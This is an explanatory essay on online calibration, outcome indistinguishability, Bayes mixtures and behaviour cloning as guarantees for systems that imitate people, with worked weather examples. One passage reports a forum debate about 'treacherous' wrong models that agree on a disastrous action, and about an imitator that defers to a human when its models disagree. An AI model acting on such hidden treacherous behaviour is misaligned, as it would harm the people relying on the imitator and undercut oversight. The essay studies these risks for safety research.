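# Online calibration and outcome indistinguishability on adversarial sequences, and their use as guarantees for systems that imitate people

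## What does it mean to predict well when an opponent chooses the outcomes?

Online forecasting means assigning probabilities to events that arrive one at a time, such as rain tomorrow, sepsis in the next twelve hours, or the next word of a text. Statisticians usually assume that such events come from a stable random source and try to estimate it. Another line of work supposes instead that an opponent chooses every outcome, and asks what a forecaster can still guarantee. Even then, a forecaster can stay calibrated, so that it rains on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and can also pass every test on a fixed list.

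These results matter for systems that imitate people. A language model predicts the next word and writes by sampling from its prediction. A model that has learned to predict one person's words can act in that person's place, and how far to trust it in that role depends on what "predicting well" means.

### The forecasting game

The game runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$ the forecaster sees a context (a patient's record, the air pressure, the text so far) and states a probability $p_t$ that some event will happen. The forecaster then learns the outcome $y_t$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The adversary knows the forecaster's method and picks the outcomes, and sometimes the contexts too. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^{2/3}* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the usual timing. Both sides move at once, both may randomise and use everything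 that happened before, and the adversary does not see the current forecast before choosing. If the adversary could see the forecast first, it could choose 1 whenever $p_t$ was below $1/2$ and 0 otherwise, and every forecast would be off by at least $1/2$.

Adversaries differ in how much they can react. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) defines an adaptive adversary as one that chooses each outcome after seeing all earlier forecasts and outcomes, and an oblivious adversary as one that fixes the whole sequence before play begins. An oblivious adversary may know the forecaster's method, and even simulate it, but cannot respond to the actual forecasts. Weather is plausibly oblivious, since forecasts do not affect it. Patients' outcomes do depend on forecasts, because doctors treat the patients whose forecasts are alarming, and a conversation partner reacts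 to nearly everything. Since an oblivious adversary is a special case of an adaptive one, a guarantee against adaptive adversaries covers both.

Independent draws are much easier for a forecaster than either. If the outcomes are tosses of a fair coin, a forecaster who says one half every time is off only by chance. Over 10,000 tosses, the number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, and over $T$ tosses the typical difference is proportional to $\sqrt{T}$. Even a forecaster who knows the coin is fair will therefore usually not match the observed frequency exactly.

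### Calibration error on a ten-day record

In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, described calibration as a comparison between forecasts and frequencies: collect the days with a forecast near some value and look at how often it rained on them. To turn this into a number, let $n(p)$ be the number of rounds with forecast $p$, and $m(p)$ the number of those rounds on which the event happened. Then

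$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{p} \left| m(p) - p \cdot n(p) \right| .$$

Consider ten days of invented weather.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure | falling | steady | steady | falling | falling | steady | falling | falling | steady | steady |
| Forecast of rain | 80% | 20% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
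| Rain | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | no | no |

The five forecasts of 20 percent add up to one rainy day, and it rained once, so the gap is 0. The three forecasts of 80 percent add up to 2.4 rainy days, and it rained twice, so the gap is 0.4. The two forecasts of 50 percent add up to one rainy day, and it rained on both days, so the gap is 1. The calibration error is the sum of these gaps, 1.4. Some papers divide it by the number of rounds, which gives 0.14 per day.

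A known flaw of this measure, which Ji and Gu illustrate, is that tiny changes to the forecasts can change the error greatly. If a forecaster says 50 percent on all ten days and five of them are wet, the error is 0. If the forecaster had instead said 50.1 percent, 50.2 percent and so on, never repeating a value, each day would form its own group and the error would rise to about 5, although the advice is practically the same.

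The constant forecast shows a worse problem. Its calibration error is 0, lower than that of the forecaster in the table, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to tell one day from another. For example, suppose an umbrella vendor takes 100 euros on a wet day and nothing on a dry one, and opening the stall costs 60 euros. With a forecast of 50 percent, the vendor expects to take 50 euros, so he stays at home for all ten days and earns nothing. A forecaster who said 80 percent when the pressure was falling and 20 percent when it was steady would also have had a calibration error of 0, because four of the five falling days and one of the five steady days were wet. A vendor who followed these forecasts would have opened on the five falling days and made a profit of 100 euros.

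Dawid remarked that a forecaster who always quotes the long-run frequency of rain would be calibrated without being good. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives the example of weather that alternates strictly between rain and sun. One forecaster says 100 percent and 0 percent on the right days, another says 50 percent throughout, and both are calibrated. Foster and Hart prefer to judge expertise by the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome. It is the exact sum of a calibration term and a refinement term, where refinement is the average variance of the outcomes among days that share a forecast. On the ten-day record, the constant forecast scores 0.25, all of it refinement. The forecaster in the table does better, scoring 0.202 (0.055 for calibration and 0.147 for refinement). Its calibration is poorer, but its forecasts are sharper, meaning that they help separate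 rainy days from dry ones.

Foster and Hart have another reason to distrust calibration as a mark of expertise. Anyone can achieve it, whatever the weather does, by following a procedure that uses no knowledge of meteorology.

### Events that happen only once

Defining a good forecast as one that equals the true probability works for a coin, because anyone can toss it again. Collina, Globus-Harris and Roth (2026) point out in *Calibration, Decisions, and Collaboration in Learning* that most of what people want predicted can't be repeated like this. No two existing texts share the same fifty-page opening, so nobody can gather a sample of continuations and count how often the next word was "slept". Similarly, no two patients have the same history and sequence of vital signs.

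When forecasters have only a handful of measurements for each patient, they can sort patients into a small number of types and define a patient's probability of survival as the fraction of that type who survive (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020, *Outcome Indistinguishability*). If the record includes a whole genome, each patient is the only one of their type, and this definition no longer works. Forecasters could use broader groups instead, but they would have to choose which ones. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, give the example of Alice, whose insurer wants to know her chance of dying within a year. Her age, blood pressure and job each place her in a different group with a different death rate, and nothing in the data identifies one of these rates as hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

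Roth and colleagues also describe two worlds that no record of rain could tell apart. In one, the probability of rain is one half every day. In the other, God chose the rainy days at random before the start of time, so the probability on each day is already 0 or 1. Some forecasts are still better than others, because data can refute a forecast without revealing the true probabilities. If someone predicted new days with a lower squared error than the constant forecast of one half, people who believed that forecast would have to give it up.

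In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) takes the more radical view that every probability is the output of some prediction method and none is a plain fact about the world. This applies even to roulette, where Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device in the 1960s that predicted outcomes better than uniform odds, and used it in casinos. For Höltgen, probabilities are useful because of calibration on finite sets. If the forecasts for a set of events add up to the number that occur, a person with the same stake in each event can work out the total payoff in advance. In the umbrella vendor's case, the constant forecast correctly predicts total takings of 500 euros over ten open days, but it doesn't help the vendor choose which days to open.

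### Three standards of success

Full matching is the most demanding standard. It supposes that the person to be imitated, the demonstrator, does have a probability distribution over what to do next, and it asks the imitator's distribution to be close to it. Suppose a person would answer yes to some question with probability 0.9 and no with probability 0.1, while the imitator's figures are 0.8 and 0.2. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, here 0.1. KL divergence is the average, over the person's own behaviour, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

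$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

With $P$ for the person, $Q$ for the imitator and natural logarithms, this comes to $0.9 \log(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 \log(0.1/0.2) \approx 0.037$. KL divergence is not symmetric (the other direction gives 0.044), and it becomes infinite if the imitator assigns probability zero to something the person sometimes does. By Pinsker's inequality, total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which is about 0.14 in the example.

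Low regret is a weaker requirement, and it does not assume that a true distribution exists. Regret is the forecaster's total loss minus the total loss of the best rule, in hindsight, from some comparison class. For words, the loss is usually log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80 percent forecast of rain has a loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it stays dry. Jia, Polyanskiy and Rakhlin (2025), in *On the Minimax Regret of Sequential Probability Assignment via Square-Root Entropy*, define regret for arbitrary sequences and treat next-word prediction as an instance, with the preceding words as the context. Over the ten days, the forecaster in the table has a total log loss of 5.94 and the constant forecaster 6.93. Suppose the comparison class contains all rules that fix one probability for falling pressure and one for steady pressure.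 The best of these is the barometer rule, with a loss of 5.00, so the regrets are 0.94 and 1.93. If the class held only constant forecasts, the constant forecaster would have no regret, so a low regret means little unless the class is known.

Regret is harder to interpret when the adversary is adaptive. It compares the forecaster with an alternative rule on the same outcomes, but the adversary chose those outcomes in response to the forecaster and might have chosen others in response to the rule. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* and *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) consider policy regret, which accounts for how the adversary would have responded to the alternative. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* proves that one kind of regret can be small while the other grows in proportion to the length of the game.

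When outcomes come from a fixed distribution, minimizing log loss again leads to matching the full distribution. Multiplying a language model's probabilities for each next token (a word or word fragment) gives the probability of a whole text, so the KL divergence between source and model over a text of $n$ tokens is $n$ times the model's excess loss per token. In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) show that any yes-or-no test on the next $k$ tokens can distinguish the model from the source with an advantage of at most $\sqrt{k\varepsilon/2}$, where $\varepsilon$ is that excess loss. An excess of 0.01 limits a test on two tokens to an advantage of 0.1 and a test on fifty tokens to 0.5. At two hundred tokens the bound reaches 1, so a small excess loss per token does not rule out a large difference over a long text.

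The third standard, passing tests, uses checks that the true probabilities would pass if such probabilities existed. A test scores each combination of context, forecast and outcome, and an auditor compares its average score on the real record with its average on outcomes sampled from the forecasts. Suppose a test scores 1 when the pressure was falling and it rained, and 0 otherwise. Its average on the real record over the ten days is 0.4. Outcomes sampled from the constant forecast would give 0.25 on average, so this forecaster fails the test even though its calibration error is 0. The corresponding average is 0.34 for the forecaster in the table and exactly 0.4 for the barometer rule. Dwork and colleagues used the name outcome indistinguishability for passing every test in a stated class. *Defensive Generation* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extended it in the online setting to outcomes with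 many possible values, such as words.

Running such a test doesn't require knowing a true probability, which is its great advantage over full matching, but it protects only against the failures on the list. An imitator within a small total variation distance of the person passes every test to within that distance, whereas one that passes a thousand tests may still differ from the person in a way that none of them checks.

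### A person as the source of outcomes

Imitating a person fits this game if the outcome is the person's next word or action. The context is everything that has happened so far, the forecast is a probability distribution over what the person will do next, and the imitator acts by sampling from that distribution. Training a model on next-token prediction with log loss is a special case of behaviour cloning, the most basic method of learning to imitate from recorded actions (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025, *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*).

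Assuming an adversary is useful in imitation, even though the demonstrator is seldom hostile, because the contexts stop resembling the training data once the imitator starts to act. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, observed that the learner's own predictions affect what it sees next, which breaks the usual assumption of independent draws. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, treat the demonstrator and imitator as policies that map a whole history to the next action, in an environment that never restarts. Their example is a sales representative who deals with clients by email. One badly judged message can take the relationship somewhere the demonstrator would never have taken it, with no way to start over. A guarantee that holds on every sequence covers such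 unfamiliar histories without any assumption about how they arose.

The guarantee applies only while somebody reveals the outcomes. When the imitator writes an email, no one observes what the person would have written, so the forecast for that round can't be checked. Cohen and colleagues have their imitator hand some decisions back to the person, less often as time goes on, and the outcomes are observed in those rounds.

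Full matching would give the strongest assurance about a system that acts in a person's place, but nobody can directly measure the distribution to be matched in contexts that occur only once. A forecaster can pass a fixed class of tests on any sequence, and an auditor can check that it did. Whether this weaker guarantee can replace full matching depends on which tests the class contains, how hard they are to pass, and what an imitator can still do wrong after passing them all.

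## How close to a person's full distribution can an imitator get?

The distribution from which a person draws their next word can't be observed directly, but a designer can write down many models of it and compare them using the person's recorded behaviour. A Bayes mixture does this by averaging the models' predictions, weighting each model by its initial weight and how well it has predicted since. The mixture has a simple guarantee that holds on every sequence, and much of the theory of imitation is an attempt to extend a similar guarantee to systems that must act.

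### The price of not knowing which model is right

Write $\nu(y_{1:T})$ for the product of the probabilities that a model $\nu$ gave to the outcomes that occurred. The designer assigns each model a prior weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to 1. The mixture's probability for the whole sequence is the weighted average

$$\xi(y_{1:T}) = \sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\,\nu(y_{1:T}),$$

and its forecast for outcome $t$ is the ratio $\xi(y_{1:t})/\xi(y_{1:t-1})$.

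In the ten-day weather example, suppose a mixture starts with weight one half on the barometer rule (80 percent when the pressure is falling, 20 percent when it is steady) and one half on the constant forecast of 50 percent. On day 1 the pressure is falling and the mixture forecasts 65 percent. It rains, so the weight of the barometer rule rises to $0.8/(0.8+0.5) \approx 0.62$. On day 2 the pressure is steady and the mixture forecasts about 32 percent. After ten days the barometer rule's weight is 0.87. The mixture's total log loss is 5.56, against 5.00 for the barometer rule and 6.93 for the constant forecast.

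The mixture can never do much worse than its best component. Let $L$ stand for total log loss. Then for every model $\nu$ in the mixture,

$$\begin{aligned} L_\xi &= -\ln \xi(y_{1:T}) && \text{(the forecasts multiply to } \xi(y_{1:T})\text{)}\\ &\le -\ln\big(w(\nu)\,\nu(y_{1:T})\big) && \text{(a sum is at least as large as any one of its terms)}\\ &= L_\nu + \ln\frac{1}{w(\nu)}. \end{aligned}$$

The proof makes no assumption about where the outcomes came from, so the bound holds even against an adaptive adversary. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the mixture's total log loss on a text of any length is at most $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$ nats more than the best model's (a nat is the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). That is at most 0.07 nats a word over 100 words, and a negligible amount per word over a million. With a million models, the bound on the total only doubles, to 13.8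 nats.

This bounds regret, so it guarantees a low loss only if some model in the mixture has a low loss. Suppose the mixture contains one model that always says 90 percent and another that always says 10 percent. On the ten-day record, the mixture and both models each have a loss of 12.04, far more than the constant forecast. An equal average of the two models would give 50 percent, but the mixture gives more weight to whichever model is ahead. Low regret also doesn't guarantee calibration, since every deterministic forecaster, including a mixture, is badly miscalibrated on some sequence.

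Much more follows if the outcomes really do come from one of the models, say $\mu$. Averaging the inequality over sequences drawn from $\mu$ turns the left side into a KL divergence, which splits into one term per round:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_\mu\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot \mid y_{<t}) \,\|\, \xi(\cdot \mid y_{<t})\big) \;\le\; \ln \frac{1}{w(\mu)} .$$

The limit is the same for every $T$, so the forecasts converge to the person's true probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, a total variation distance above 0.1 on a word adds at least 0.02 nats of KL divergence. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the mixture therefore exceeds that distance on at most about 345 words on average, however long the person writes.

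This is full matching, but only for a predictor that is given each word the person writes. Suppose the mixture instead starts with no record of the person and writes by itself, treating each word it samples as if the person had written it. Its text then has the distribution $\xi$, which is the same as picking one of the 1,000 models uniformly at random and using it for the whole text. With probability 0.999 the imitator behaves like somebody else. The KL divergence from person to imitator over the whole text is still at most 6.9 nats, so a bound of that size does not rule out almost complete failure.

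### Asking the demonstrator when the models disagree

Cohen and colleagues' imitator avoids this problem by acting only as far as its plausible models agree. It updates the models' weights only on actions the demonstrator chose, so its own actions never count as evidence about the person. At each step it ranks the models by current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of all models ranked at or above it, where $\alpha$ is a small number the designer picks. It then takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator defers to the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

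For example, suppose two models are left in the top set. One gives probability 0.9 to yes and 0.1 to no, and the other gives 0.7 and 0.3. The imitator answers yes with probability 0.7, answers no with probability 0.1, and asks the demonstrator with probability 0.2. If the first model is the true one, the demonstrator answers no to a tenth of the questions they are asked, so the overall probability of no is 0.12, compared with 0.10 for the demonstrator alone.

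The same arithmetic works in general. Let $\theta$ be the probability that the imitator asks the demonstrator. As long as the true model is in the top set, the probability that the imitator takes an action without asking is at most the demonstrator's probability of taking it, and asking adds at most $\theta$ times the demonstrator's probability. So no action is more than $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, and an action the demonstrator would never take has probability zero.

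Two theorems make this useful. The first is that the true model stays in the top set for ever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior weight, so $\alpha$ has to be well below $w$. The second limits the asking. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ possible actions,

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3 \;\le\; s, \qquad s = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

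Because the sum is finite, the probability of asking must tend to zero, but the imitator may still ask infinitely often. If $\theta_t$ fell like $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, the sum of cubes would be finite, and the imitator would ask about 2,000 times in a million steps.

Over $t$ steps the factors $1+\theta$ multiply, and the logarithm of their product is at most the sum of the $\theta$'s. If the sum of their cubes is at most $s$, the sum of the $\theta$'s is at most $s^{1/3}t^{2/3}$. Cohen and colleagues prove a bound of this order on the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator, so the divergence per step goes to zero. Because the divergence in this direction is finite, the imitator never does anything the demonstrator would never do, although it may leave out some things the demonstrator would do.

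Their main theorem concerns bad events. Suppose an event would have had probability $p$ over $t$ steps had the demonstrator acted throughout. For small $p$, its probability under the imitator is at most roughly

$$\frac{t^2 s}{\left(\ln (1/p)\right)^3},$$

plus the small probability $\alpha/w$ that the true model drops out of the top set. The bound goes to zero as $p$ does, so sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely.

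A toy example from Cohen and colleagues helps show how unlikely is sufficient. A travel agency employee picks restaurants for three clients. Each client has four preferences, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, and the employee satisfies each one with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That gives $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible models. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator consulted the employee about 487 times in 32,768 steps, averaged over 20 runs. Clients make requests in three of every eight steps, so it consulted the employee on roughly 4 percent of requests. A client would leave as soon as some other set of preferences explained the recommendations 100 times better than their own, but no client left.

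If all the models start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, and the bound on bad events drops below 1 only when $p$ is less than about $e^{-6 \times 10^{19}}$. At these settings, the theorem therefore covers only events that the employee would essentially never cause, though in practice the imitator did far better than the theorem guarantees. The theorem is the first to show that such a guarantee is possible without restarts.

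The proof also assumes that the demonstrator is one of the models. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is infeasible in many settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. The designer must also guess $w$ to set $\alpha$, and must compute the weights. The theory allows the models to be all programs that run in linear time, with shorter programs weighted more heavily, and the imitator is then computable in principle. In the restaurant example, the calculation was easy because the weights split into twelve independent parts.

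The sharpest objection to the work, when it appeared on an online forum as *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, was about the dependence on $w$. One commenter imagined $N$ models, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On all but one decision, a single wrong model dissents. On the remaining decision, all the wrong models agree on a disastrous action and only the correct one dissents. Every decision has a lone dissenter, and the imitator can't tell whether it is the correct model, so it has to ask every time. The number of questions therefore grows like $1/w$, while the mixture's excess loss grows only like $\ln(1/w)$. The commenter thought that $w$ for a real person might be below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

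In reply, one of the paper's authors said that the case was contrived, and that most wrong models of a person would fail on the first paragraph they had to predict, so their number would at first halve repeatedly. Another commenter sketched a rule that needs fewer questions, for deterministic models and two actions. It assumes that models of the treacherous kind have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$. The imitator acts when the models favouring one action outweigh the others by more than $\epsilon$, or when all remaining models agree, and otherwise asks. At first each question removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one model of weight $w$ or more. The total is around $\log(1/\epsilon) + \epsilon/w$ questions. With $\epsilon$ at 1 percent and $w$ at 0.01 percent, that is about a hundred questions, whereas the hard case could require 10,000. The first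 commenter accepted the calculation but thought there was a significant chance that the ratio $\epsilon/w$ is $2^{100}$ or more, and nobody in the discussion had a way to measure it.

### Cloning behaviour from records

Developers usually record what a person did and search for the one policy in some class that gives the record the highest probability, rather than averaging over models. This is behaviour cloning with log loss. The imitator then acts without the demonstrator.

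Theorists long thought that errors in behavior cloning would compound. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that an imitator that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step, in situations the demonstrator would reach, can fall short of the demonstrator's total reward over $H$ steps by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon H^2$, because one early error can lead to errors at every later step.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that log loss avoids this. They measured error by the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions $P$ and $Q$ of entire trajectories (records of everything that happens from start to finish),

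$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_{x} \left(\sqrt{P(x)} - \sqrt{Q(x)}\right)^2 .$$

It runs from 0 to 2, and total variation distance is never larger than $D_H$. Their starting point is a standard fact about maximum likelihood. If the demonstrator's policy belongs to a finite class $\Pi$ and the record holds $n$ independent trajectories, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n} .$$

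The condition that the class contains the demonstrator is called realizability. With 1,000 policies, 10,000 recorded trajectories and a 1 percent risk of failure, $D_H^2$ is at most 0.0023 and the total variation distance is at most 0.048. The length of the trajectories does not appear in the bound. For any measure that scores entire trajectories between 0 and 1, the imitator's average score would be within 0.048 of the demonstrator's.

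If a demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator and the demonstrator produce the same history up to the first step at which they disagree. The chance of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whichever of them is in control. For such a demonstrator, the loss of quality falls like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. If the demonstrator acts at random, as people do when they choose words, the loss generally falls only like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many records instead of twice as many. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can beat this rate in general, even if it can consult the demonstrator during training.

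They also found an exception in which an imitator can perform well without full matching. In a two-step task, the demonstrator's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, and the second is a simple correction that depends on the first. An imitator trained only on records has to learn the complicated pattern. One that can ask the demonstrator what to do after its own clumsy first move learns the correction from a few episodes and performs just as well, without matching the first move.

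Foster and colleagues ran experiments with horizons of 50 to 500 steps. When the imitator learned to make a simulated two-legged figure walk or to play the Atari game Beam Rider, the gap between demonstrator and imitator hardly changed with the horizon, and in Beam Rider it shrank slightly. The gap did grow with string length in a third task, which was to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that every bracket closes in the right order. In that task, demonstrator and imitator were both small six-layer transformers, the type of neural network used for language models. Foster and colleagues attribute the growth to longer strings requiring a more complicated demonstrator, and therefore a larger class. As evidence, they report that the size of the demonstrator network's weights, a rough proxy for its complexity, also grew with length.

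In all these experiments the imitator had the same architecture as the demonstrator, so the imitator's model class was certain to contain the demonstrator. This cannot be arranged when the demonstrator is a person.

### When no model in the class is right

Suppose a person answers yes or no with equal probability, except on one subject, which comes up in one conversation out of a thousand and where they always say yes. The class contains two models. Model A matches the person exactly in ordinary conversations but gives yes a probability of only 1 percent on the rare subject. Model B matches the person exactly on the rare subject but says yes 54.5 percent of the time everywhere else.

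A's excess log loss relative to the person is $0.001 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.0046$ per answer, and B's is about 0.0041, so training on log loss with enough data selects B. But in a conversation of 500 answers, B says yes about 272 times, compared with 250 for the person, and the total variation distance between their distributions over such conversations is about 0.69. For A the distance is at most 0.001 at any length, because A matches the person exactly in 999 conversations out of 1,000.

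Rohatgi and colleagues proved that this happens in general. For texts of $H$ words, even when every model in the class gives reasonable probabilities to everything, the best model can be at squared Hellinger distance $\varepsilon^2$ from the truth while log loss selects one at a squared distance of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to the maximum possible. The table shows how far other methods reduce the factor of $H$.

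| Method | Factor by which the squared distance can exceed that of the best model | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | Proportional to $H$; unlimited if some model gives probabilities near zero | |
| Log loss, with the demonstrator's own probabilities blended in | About $H$, up to logarithms | Requires those probabilities |
| Any loss that adds up over single words | At least proportional to $H$ in the worst case | |
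| Fitting chunks of $K$ words | $H/K$ | Cost explodes with $K$; proved only for simple models over two symbols |
| Comparing whole texts between pairs of models | A constant | Impractical to compute |

Blending in the demonstrator's probabilities requires access to them, which we have when a small network copies a larger one but not when the demonstrator is a person. The last method, the $\rho$-estimator, looks for a model that no other model in the class beats on the recorded texts. It compares the probabilities of whole texts through a function that stays between $-1$ and $1$, so one very bad prediction, like A's on the rare subject, can't dominate the total. Its guarantee shows that the recorded texts contain enough information to pick a good model, but finding that model means optimising over two models at once, and each comparison involves a product over the whole text.

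A cleverer algorithm probably can't be much more accurate and still be fast. Rohatgi and colleagues assume that a standard problem in cryptography is hard, namely recovering a hidden set of bits from noisy reports of whether their sum is odd or even. Under that assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor that grows more slowly than every fixed power of $H$, even for simple models with fixed features. A factor like $\sqrt{H}$ remains possible. The result on losses that add up over words has an acknowledged limitation. In its construction the best model is at a distance of only $2^{-H}$, so the chosen model could be $H$ times worse and still be excellent. The result for log loss and the example of A and B do not have this weakness.

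The problem arises in single predictions as well as long texts. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) studies single predictions and measures the average absolute error of the probabilities. When the best model in the class has an error of $\varepsilon$, the one with the lowest log loss can have an error of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For example, log loss may select a model with an error of about 0.01 when the class contains one with an error of 0.0001.

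Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, reach a more favourable conclusion by measuring the KL divergence between whole texts, which is the quantity that log loss minimises. They show that, for any small $\epsilon$, ordinary training comes within a factor of $1+\epsilon$ of the best model in the class at any length, apart from an error due to limited data, which grows with $H$ and shrinks with more data. The same holds for a mixture of models weighted by past success, provided that no model's probability falls too far below the true one. They regard the factor of $H$ as an artefact of the Hellinger distance.

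Log loss chooses correctly between A and B by the standard of KL divergence, since the divergences over 500 answers are 2.3 and 2.0 nats. But that standard is too weak for someone who has to rely on the imitator. Total variation distance limits how much more often the imitator can do something harmful, and a KL divergence of 2.0 guarantees only that this distance is at most about 0.93 (by the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is stronger than Pinsker's for large divergences). KL divergence also adds up over the words of a text, so coming close to the best model in the class does not help if that model is itself slightly wrong on every word. What looks like an artefact under KL divergence is therefore a real failure under total variation distance.

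### A text that is easy to write and hard to predict

The problems so far have come from the class of models or the way of choosing among them. For some texts, it is also true that no next-word predictor of reasonable size works well, however it is trained. Cao and Vempala give the example of documents that say "The prime factors of 49990139543 are", followed by the factors. Anyone with a computer can quickly produce such documents with much longer numbers by picking two large primes at random, multiplying them, and writing down the product followed by the primes.

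Suppose each document gives a product of two large primes and then its factors. If a next-word model matched the distribution of these documents, a user could type in any such product and read off the factors, so the model would be a fast factoring algorithm, which cryptographers generally assume does not exist. Assuming that every fast algorithm fails on at least 99 percent of such products, Cao and Vempala conclude that, for long enough documents, the total variation distance between the documents and the output of any polynomial-time next-word model is at least 0.99. Multiplying the factors and comparing the result with the product is enough to tell the two apart. The same paper proves that training on next words makes a model pass all tests of bounded size on short stretches of text, though the network's running time may have to grow exponentially with the length of the stretch.

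In *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling*, Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) determine exactly when this obstacle arises for samplers that see only the text so far, plus perhaps a few bits of private memory. When a text gives a product and then its factors, the product fully determines the factors, yet they look random to any fast algorithm. Their apparent uncertainty therefore exceeds their real uncertainty, which is zero. Building on work by Vadhan and Zheng, the paper proves that a fast next-word sampler for a distribution exists if and only if this excess, added up over the whole text, is small. The result applies to every fast sampler, so better training or more data cannot remove the obstacle.

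A little private memory doesn't help either, because a sampler without memory can simulate one with $k$ bits by being about $2^k$ times larger, which for twenty bits is a factor of about a million. With a few hundred bits the simulation becomes infeasible, so the argument no longer applies, and a sampler with that much memory can choose the primes beforehand and remember them. A sampler that can insert words anywhere also succeeds, because, as Arnon and colleagues point out, it can write the factors first and then put their product in front.

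People have both of these freedoms. A mathematician who states a theorem and then proves it has usually found the proof first, and the author of a report may write the summary last and place it at the top. To predict such a text from left to right, an imitator has to reconstruct work that the text does not show. A model that writes hidden notes before its visible answer also has a large private memory, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. But records of people's writing do not normally include their notes, so training on the visible text alone gives the model no examples of them.

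### Which assumptions survive contact with people and networks

Realizability is the least plausible assumption behind full matching when the system imitates a person. With neural networks, the class is whatever the architecture can express, and the bracket experiment suggests that the class needed may grow with the length of the text. Designers sometimes create a mismatch themselves. People who train robots often round continuous movements to a fixed list of actions, and *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) shows that this leaves a gap between the learned policy and the executed one that no amount of data removes.

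The mixture bound avoids the assumption, but it applies to an average over all the models, and training a network produces only one. A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* compared training to a search for the most probable hypothesis. The paper's author explained in the same discussion that the known error bounds for such predictors grow like $1/w$ instead of $\ln(1/w)$. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the bound would be on the order of 1,000 instead of 6.9.

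A person's data also don't fit the theory of behaviour cloning, which assumes independent trajectories from an unchanging source. A person has only one life and changes by learning from it, and records of that life cover only the situations the person encountered. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that, in the control of physical systems, fitting a demonstrator's data guarantees a match only near the demonstrator's own trajectories. Cohen and colleagues' method needs neither restarts nor independent trajectories, but the person has to remain available to answer questions.

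Finally, even if an imitator did match a person, it would be hard to tell. Its log loss on the person's writing is the person's own unpredictability plus the KL divergence, and we can measure only the sum. A loss of 1.2 nats per word could come from a perfect model of someone whose word choices carry 1.2 nats of uncertainty, or from a model that is off by 0.1 nats per word for someone whose word choices carry 1.1. Over 500 words, that error adds up to a divergence of 50 nats. Comparing two models on the same text shows which has the lower divergence, but not how far either is from the person.

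## How can a forecaster stay calibrated on every sequence?

A deterministic forecaster, one that always gives the same forecast after the same history, cannot stay calibrated against an adversary who knows its method. Even without seeing the current forecast, the adversary can work it out from the history and make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 1/2.

Every forecast is then off by at least 1/2, and the errors can't cancel because all days with the same forecast have the same weather. The calibration error over $T$ days is therefore at least $T/2$.

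Laplace's rule, a standard way of estimating a frequency, forecasts $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ wet days out of $n$. On day 1 it forecasts 50 percent, so the adversary keeps the day dry. On day 2 it forecasts 33 percent, so the adversary makes it rain. The weather keeps alternating, and over ten days the forecasts are 50 percent on every odd day and 33, 40, 43, 44 and 45 percent on the even days. Most of these are close to the overall frequency of one half, yet the calibration error is 5.4. An oblivious adversary could produce the same sequence by simulating the rule.

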